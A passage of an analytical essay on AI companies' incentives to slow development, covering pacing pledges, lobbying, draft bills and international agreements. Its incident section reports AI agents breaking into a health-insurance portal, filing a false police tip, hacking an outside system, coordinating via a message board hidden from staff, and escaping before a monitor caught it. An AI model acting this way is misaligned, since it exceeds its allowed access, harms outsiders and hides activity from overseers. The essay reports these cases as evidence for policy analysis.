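On September 12, between the two pauses, Amodei proposed three steps toward pacing. Anthropic promised to take only one of them alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The other two, common limits for companies in democratic countries and an agreement that would include authoritarian governments, depended on others. Amodei argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well, but he didn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China.

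Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had already said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. But refusing the dare wouldn't show that a firm was insincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma a sincere firm and one that only wanted to hobble its competitors would both refuse.

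The calls had some cost. AI stocks fell that week, as Martin noted. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI still had access to investors, and by November it was raising $11 billion privately. Anthropic went public about ten weeks after Amodei's essay.

The firms also kept releasing new models. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on November 5 (OpenAI's *Safety* page lists it). Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169, so OpenAI had evidently finished a model under the name that caused so much alarm in August. By November 17, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's model.

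None of this broke a promise. Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" and that pacing didn't mean halting training, and he hadn't said how much slower Anthropic would go. The test scores also can't show how fast the companies would have moved without the calls. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. He also repeated that he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

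### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic quickly kept its promise about evaluators. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

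This practice spread between close rivals in about a month, which is some evidence for Amodei's "race to the top". But the White House Accord had recommended similar steps in September, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. Firms also give up fairly little by adopting the practice, because the evaluators check and report but the company still decides whether to stop. The evaluators could still make later restraint easier, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can sustain pacing only if they find out soon enough when a rival is cheating.

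### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written down what they might do if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, provided it first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment.

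In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Under the new policy, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic therefore won't necessarily slow down when a rival is level or ahead, which is what the rivalry view predicts.

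Such clauses can be written in good faith. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it knows the other will race if it doesn't, so a conditional promise can sustain a slowdown. That requires both firms to watch the same measure of danger and agree on what counts as a breach. The companies' clauses leave that judgment to the company that wants to be released from its promise. If every firm had such a clause, the least careful firm could set the standard for all, much as in Polborn's model.

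The August pause is the best evidence that a written commitment can still matter. OpenAI slowed Astra as its framework required, while Anthropic kept going. Within days, though, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. The company says it now demands stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, so the new version could well be stricter, but a firm that writes its own rules can also loosen them when they become expensive.

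### What outsiders learned late

The companies were slower to disclose harm than to announce safeguards. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

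An AI model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system because a testing company had set up the test incorrectly (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)).

Limited monitoring caused part of the delay. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that its employees didn't know about. Forlini reports that the company had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. Better monitoring would have cost OpenAI money, while much of the harm it could have prevented would have fallen on other people. If companies leave harm to others out of their decisions, we would expect them to spend too little on this kind of monitoring.

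OpenAI improved after the incidents began to hurt it. In September, its monitor detected the escape within minutes, and the company told the public five days later. By October 16, it had also published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June (Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. These are real precautions, but most came after outsiders had already suffered some of the harm.

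METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on October 20, casts doubt on the company's reason for not pausing. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable of such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

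Anthropic appears to have relied on this report in August when it said it didn't need to pause. If METR is right, not pausing may have been reasonable at the time, but the reason for it will disappear as the models improve. METR published this criticism five days after Anthropic announced new access for METR's staff, which is a modest sign that access hasn't made the evaluators timid.

### A race game played by people and language models

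There are few public cases, and each has several possible explanations. Domingos and Han built a simpler test, the game mentioned earlier as an example of Deadlock. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) repeated the game with language models as the players and compared them with the people in the original experiment.

Two players act as competing companies. In each round, both secretly choose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The player also earns points straight away:

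| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each. A winner may then lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this equals the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A player who finishes behind always keeps its points.

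In a nine-round race where each player sticks to one choice throughout, these rules give the following expected points:

| Maximum risk | Each, if both are safe | The only unsafe player | The safe player against it | Each, if both are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and both players prefer the outcome where both are unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, the table describes a trust game. But real players can switch between rounds, which makes restraint fragile. Against a rival that always chooses safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that round carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so it is worth 99 points instead of 59. A careful player is deterred from trying this because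 it expects the rival to respond in the next round.

Domingos and Han found no clear difference in people's choices between the middle and highest risks, a comparison they had planned in advance. A model in which successful strategies spread through a population predicts a large one, with unsafe choices 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. Further analysis suggests that people paid more attention to the race than to the level of risk. Players were more likely to make the unsafe choice after their rival had done so, and when they had fallen behind.

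Over the first five rounds, with all treatments combined, the shares of unsafe choices were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models' choices are weak evidence about competition, because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. In another test, spelling out the arithmetic of each choice raised unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules hadn't changed.

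Instructions also affected how often GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option. In races with three to five players, it did so 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

The human results are more useful, but the players were making a few anonymous choices for points, not running companies with boards, regulators and employees who might resign. A setback in the game also hurts only the winner, so the experiment can't test whether people ignore losses to the public or whether a shared danger would restrain them.

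The experiment does test how people respond to a rival when the risk is their own, but the companies' behavior only partly matches the players'. If firms copied each other as the players did, OpenAI's pause in August should have made Anthropic more willing to pause, but Anthropic kept going. The players also took more risks when they were behind. Anthropic's February 2026 policy fits that pattern more closely, because it promises a delay only if the company is in the lead.

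## How AI firms lobby on national rules

In November, OpenAI complained that a lab can lose ground if it holds back alone, and proposed shared limits instead. Companies can't easily impose such limits on each other, so whether the limits are adopted depends heavily on what companies ask lawmakers to do.

### What a selfish firm would ask for

The earlier example of two firms with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe gives a rough prediction. Without a rule, both firms race and each can expect $24 billion. Firm A would value different rules as follows:

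| Rule | Value to A | Change for A |
|---|---|---|
| None, so both race | $24 billion | |
| Only A has to pace | $8 billion | −$16 billion |
| Both have to pace | $30 billion | +$6 billion |
| Only B has to pace | $40 billion | +$16 billion |

Firm A has an incentive to oppose a rule that binds it alone and support one that binds both firms. But it would gain even more from a rule that appears to bind both and in practice restrains only B. A firm can therefore sincerely want a common rule and still lobby for details that favor it. It also has more reason to spend money on those details than on a fair rule, because B would share the benefit of a fair rule without paying for the lobbying.

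Firms' support for a common rule also depends on the prize. In the Deadlock version of the example, each firm expects $32 billion if both race, which is $2 billion more than if both pace, so both would oppose a rule that made them pace.

Suppose the government instead charges every firm that races. If the charge is $5 billion, both firms still race and each keeps $19 billion, so they oppose it. If the charge is above $16 billion, each firm earns more by pacing, whether or not the other races. Both then pace, pay nothing and end up with $30 billion each, so selfish firms should prefer the large charge to the small one.

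That result holds only if pacing removes all the danger. If pacing left a 1 percent chance of the $10 trillion public loss, and the firms had to pay for that risk in advance, each would owe $50 billion, more than its business is worth. We should therefore expect firms to favor limits on their conduct over having to pay the full cost of the harm they risk.

Established firms may also want rules that keep newcomers out. If a third firm could enter the market and cut each incumbent's business from $30 billion to $20 billion, each incumbent would be willing to pay $2 billion to comply with a rule the newcomer couldn't afford, even if the rule did nothing for safety. The rule might also benefit the public if having fewer rivals makes the race safer, but models differ on whether it does.

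### Spending on lobbyists

OpenAI and Anthropic spent record amounts on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The Norwegian outlet digi.no, citing the Financial Times, gives figures for the first half of the year in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Together they show:

| Company | April to June 2026 | January to June 2026 |
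|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | about $13 million |
| Google | | about $6.5 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $2.22 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | |

Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled from the first half of 2025 and OpenAI's nearly doubled, while Google's hardly changed. (Meta's half-year figure follows from Stan's report that its spending fell by 15 percent between the first and second quarters.)

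Spending rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. POGO must count more spending than Stan does, because its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Stan's add up to $4.4 million. Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

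These sums are tiny for the companies. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1.97 million about every 15 minutes. The totals also don't show what a company wants, because they can cover many issues and a company can lobby for or against a safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement.

Many technology companies want Congress to override state rules on AI, a step known as preemption. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, describes how a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that were pressing for preemption. Some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

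### The campaign groups

Much more money went into the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups linked to the industry. The center, which wants stricter limits on political spending, describes this as an effort to buy favorable policy and drown out the public. But the donors wanted different policies and spent millions against each other.

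The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

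The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million in two donations, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Earle reports that the nonprofit gave $3 million to a group backing a candidate in New York. Both reports could be true, because the nonprofit could have used other money for that donation.

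That candidate was Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores in a single House race. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

The industry then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in November's closest races lost. This doesn't prove that AI money hurt them, since Democrats won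 both houses of Congress that night. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where victories are also weak evidence of its influence.

The industry's spending doesn't reflect a single position on regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million is an obvious exception. OpenAI's position is less clear, because Altman has endorsed a slower pace while Brockman funds a network that favors light regulation. Brockman gave as an individual, but a firm in OpenAI's position could benefit from both approaches, with common limits if Congress is willing to pass strong ones and few limits otherwise.

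### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic could expect lawmakers to copy the bill's wording, unlike that of a public essay.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety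 or civil rights.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim 2026) calls the draft "much weaker" and says it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Hashim also worries that Congress might pass the weak bill and then consider the matter closed.

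One of the main complaints was about the evaluators who would check the companies' models. They would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. But they would need no license, and the company being checked could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Suppose five evaluators would catch a dangerous model 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of the time. Evaluators picked at random by the government would catch 70 percent on average, but if companies picked the most lenient one, it would catch 50 percent, and the stricter evaluators would soon have few customers.

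The word "imminent" may be an even bigger weakness in the bill. In an earlier example, one release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 340 million people. The expected loss was $340 billion, or 340 times the bill's damage threshold, yet a court could reasonably refuse to call that risk imminent. The danger could therefore build up over many such releases without the government having grounds to stop any of them.

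Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft translated ideas Anthropic had promoted for months, that its thresholds came from California law, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit other regulation. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. Anthropic said the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

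Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that a bill sent to Congress is a request, so a company that wants a strong law shouldn't open the negotiation with a weak one. Mowshowitz would let the government stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) concludes that the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

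The draft partly matches what we would expect from a selfish firm. It bound Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, and was weakest on the power to halt a model, which could have cost the whole industry most. But it also left people free to sue under state common law, which a company trying to avoid paying for harm would have wanted to restrict. Cimino's explanation is plausible too, since Republicans controlled Congress in October and President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation.

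### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei proposed much stronger rules. Stanton (2026) lists them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
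3. Outside evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Two of the main gaps in the October draft are therefore gone. Evaluators would need a license, and an administrative process would replace the requirement to convince a court of an imminent disaster. Amodei also reversed the emphasis on state laws. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wrote that compliance with the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, though he wants them to pay only when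 they fail to take reasonable care. As discussed under liability, that standard would let developers avoid paying for much of the harm.

The change came six weeks after the backlash over the leaked draft and less than four weeks after the election. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, as it said it would. It may also have concluded that a Democratic Congress would regulate AI anyway and that it should help write the law. But a new law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so Amodei could propose strict rules without much risk of having to follow them soon.

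The waiting period most clearly shows how a common rule changes what a firm will accept. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too. A sincere firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also do this, though a critic could call it hypocrisy.

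Anthropic took some larger steps alone. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. At the rate in Gan's main scenario, a six-week delay would cost a lab tied with two rivals almost 4 percent of its value, or nearly $70 billion for a company worth $1.75 trillion. As with OpenAI's pauses, the real cost is probably far lower. Amodei calls the steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

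Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day the essay appeared. Investors may have expected regulation to help Anthropic at its rivals' expense, which would be consistent with capture. They may instead have expected it to help every lab, since Gan's labs would all become more valuable under a common rule. The rise could also have come from unrelated news.

### The White House Accord and antitrust relief

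Companies can also support common rules that don't restrict them much. In September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it therefore leaves the race unchanged. The accord does encourage companies to admit embedded evaluators, which Amodei welcomes.

If AI firms are willing to slow down as long as they trust their rivals to do the same, a public promise and a few evaluators might give them enough confidence. But a company gives up so little by signing a promise that we can't use its signature to judge whether it would accept a real limit.

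AI companies have also discussed relief from antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety. Their case is reasonable, because two companies that agree to postpone their next models are restricting supply, which competition law generally forbids, even though the delay might protect everyone. Fear of a lawsuit could stop firms that want to slow down from agreeing to do so.

However, companies allowed to meet to discuss delays could also discuss prices, and customers would lose if price cuts like OpenAI's in October ended. A private agreement might not be safe either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that trust each other completely may take turns at dangerous development. An exemption would be much less risky if it covered only specific safety measures, expired after a fixed period and let a regulator see the terms.

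A law that limits how fast every firm can develop AI wouldn't require the companies to agree with each other, so it would avoid most of the antitrust problem. A company that asked for an antitrust exemption but opposed such a law would be asking to keep control over how much the industry slows down.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks suspects that the calls for a slowdown are a bid for regulatory capture, and Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow have made versions of the same charge. Karpf thinks Amodei's safety concerns come second to his business. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks capture is the wrong word, because the companies don't need to take over rules they created.

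Safety rules can favor large AI firms, because a company worth more than $1 trillion can afford evaluators, secure data centers and lawyers more easily than a startup can. Amodei would combine his principles with export controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. These measures would slow foreign competitors and might also make it safer for American firms to slow down, so they would be equally useful to a company concerned about safety and one seeking only commercial advantage.

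Scott Alexander replies that Amodei's fear predates Anthropic and that academics share it. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the danger, but a weaker answer to Lewis, because people who honestly fear a catastrophe can still write rules that suit their own company, perhaps without noticing.

The campaign spending also counts against the view that the warnings are a plot by the whole industry. If the leading firms and their investors all expected safety rules to protect them from competition, they should have funded the same side. Instead, the larger network opposed strict rules, and Google and Nvidia lobbied to override strict rules that states had passed. The charge is more plausible against Anthropic alone, which supports regulation and could benefit from being better prepared for it than its rivals.

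### Evidence that could settle the question

The details of the rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation, because selfish firms also gain from common rules. A rule designed to keep newcomers out would impose the same fixed costs on small developers as on large ones. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so a small developer could grow for years before they affected it. The compliance costs could still discourage it from trying to catch up with the leaders.

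The effect of a speed limit on competition also depends on its form. A law that let every company improve its models by the same amount each year would keep the leader in front, while one that stopped any company at a set level of capability until safety improved would make the leader wait as others caught up. Parekh describes Amodei's fifth principle as a set of capability thresholds that block models without matching gains in safety. Such thresholds would restrain Anthropic before most of its rivals, so they are hard to explain as a plan to protect its lead. Much would depend on who decided how much safety was enough, though, because a company that helped write the test could expect to pass it first.

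Another test is whether a company gives outsiders the power to stop its models. Anthropic's record on this is inconsistent, because Amodei publicly supports letting the government halt even internal training, while the draft that Anthropic meant to keep private would have given the government almost no power to halt a release. The draft should count for more as evidence of what Anthropic wanted in October, although Cimino's point about what Congress would accept explains part of the difference.

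When a company makes a sacrifice on its own, that is good evidence of its sincerity, though the absence of such a sacrifice proves little. Anthropic's postponed training run is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its signature on the White House Accord or its employees' donations. But the postponement can't show that the rules Anthropic wants are strong enough for the public, since a common rule that suits the companies can still be too lax.

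Anthropic's promised new draft for Congress could provide better evidence. Stanciuc reports that the company has committed to rewriting only part of the old one. If the new text includes licensed evaluators, a usable power to block models and a limit on speed, Anthropic will have asked lawmakers for what Amodei calls for in his essays. The critics will have a much stronger case if it fixes only the wording on state laws.

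## When firms gain from an international agreement and when they resist one

A national law can't slow companies in other countries, so American firms and officials tend to accept only as much delay as their lead over China allows. An international agreement could remove that limit. Whether a firm wants an agreement depends on what the agreement forbids, how long it lasts and how much of a catastrophe's cost the firm would bear.

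### Two countries that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. If the winner's system stays under control, the winner gets 1 and, in the harshest version of the model, the loser gets 0. If the system escapes control, both states lose an amount C, whichever of them built it. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on expert surveys, and pausing removes that risk.

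A pause in this model doesn't end the contest. One state still builds superintelligence, but safely, and if the two are level and both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its own chance to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/σ)).

Here σ stands for uncertainty about the technology, and the higher it is, the less a head start is worth. With σ at 0.1, racing alone gives a state an 82 percent chance of winning. State A can then expect:

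| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.1226C |
| **A races** | 0.695 − 0.1226C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

C is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of winning. If state B pauses, state A does better by pausing too when C is above about 1.6. If B races, A does better by pausing only when C is above about 8.9. Between those values the states are in a trust game, and below 1.6 they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better when both pause than when both race, so both would gain from a treaty that could punish cheating.

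The thresholds are sensitive to σ. At 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The model also makes pausing look cheap, because a pause removes all the danger and delays nothing. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

In the earlier break-even example, the harm to society from a catastrophe was 170 times the benefit of success. A state that believed this should pause even if its rival raced, yet no government has paused. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on perceived danger, which the researchers think is rising. They also mention that a ruling party facing an election may have different interests from its country.

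### Why a firm may resist a treaty that serves its country

Roussel and colleagues apply their model only to states, but it extends to firms. A firm worth $1 trillion that hopes to gain another $1 trillion by winning can't lose more than it is worth, so its C is about 1. It would race even if its rival paused, while a government with a C of 5 would hold back as long as the other side did.

The firm should still welcome a treaty to pause if inspectors can enforce it, because it expects $500 billion if both sides pause and $275 billion if both race. But it can't be relied on to keep an unenforced pause.

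A permanent ban is different, because nobody would ever win the prize. Measured in units of the prize, and counting today's position as 0, the outcomes are:

| | Both race | Both pause, then one wins safely | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (C = 1) | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Its government (C = 5) | −0.325 | 0.5 | 0 |

The government gains from the ban and the firm loses by it, although both face the same rival and the same chance of catastrophe. The only difference is that the firm counts less of the loss. A firm can therefore oppose a treaty that would benefit its own country. In this example, any government with a C above 2.8 would prefer a ban to a race.

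A long pause has a similar effect. If the firm discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, it would accept a delay of up to about six years rather than race. At 25 percent, the longest delay it would accept is under three years. The government in the table would accept any delay because it expects to lose by racing.

A firm is more willing to accept a pause if losing the race wouldn't ruin it. When the loser still gets about a quarter of what the winner gets, a firm with a C of 1 would keep even an unenforced pause as long as its rival did. But if losing would bankrupt the firm, a catastrophe could hardly make things worse for it, so its C would be close to 0.

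### Who gains from which agreement

A firm's position in the race matters too. Suppose one side has a lead that gives it an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. With the other numbers unchanged, the model's formulas give these thresholds:

| Pauses when C is above | Level rivals | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other side pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Even if the other side races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

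The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain by cutting corners. The follower's best hope is to race while the leader is careful. A pause that preserves the leader's advantage therefore appeals least to the firms and countries that are behind.

Real agreements would not all preserve that advantage. The following are predictions from the firms' incentives, not observations:

| Agreement | Leading firm | Follower | Chip maker |
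|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed limit for everyone | Keeps its lead | Is safer but stays behind | Loses some sales |
| Ban on superintelligence | Loses the prize | Can catch up to the ceiling | Loses most of its expected growth |
| Cap on computing power for training | Loses the advantage of being rich | Gains ground | Loses its largest orders |
| Sharing reports of incidents | Pays a small cost | Pays a small cost | Hardly notices |

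Open-weight developers resemble followers in most respects, and a ceiling on capability would let them catch up with closed models. But they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, or see how most users run it. An agreement requiring developers to monitor or shut down their models would be far harder for them to follow than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their models on computers they control.

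Chip makers have the clearest reason to oppose limits on training, though people would still need chips to run existing models. A chip maker might even gain from a deal with China that reopened the Chinese market to its best products.

Incident sharing is the least burdensome of the four measures for nearly everyone, so we expect governments and firms to agree on it first. It doesn't slow anyone down, and it could help firms and governments notice when a rival's system is getting out of control.

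### The most demanding draft

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that would probably last for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other powers could join later. The main limits concern training compute, counted in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs during a training run:

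| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The ceiling is well below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Developers could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones at that scale. Since better algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute, the agreement would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

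Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 useful operations a second each, they would take two years to reach the prohibited level of training computation but only a week to reach the level that requires approval. The rule would therefore be much better at preventing secret frontier training than secret medium-sized runs.

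Inspectors would need physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the hardware. Verification is still the weak point because, as Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Possible penalties range from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure.

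Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and surrender the American lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race would be worse, and admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

For the leading firms, the draft comes close to the permanent ban in the example. Most of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic rests on future growth, much of which depends on better models. The firms would be partly compensated, because their training costs would fall sharply and no newcomer could legally train a model to match the ones they already sell. But several firms have models of similar quality, so they would probably compete by cutting prices. A firm that cared only about profit would almost certainly oppose this draft, even if it would support a short, well-enforced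 speed limit.

### What the firms have said and signed

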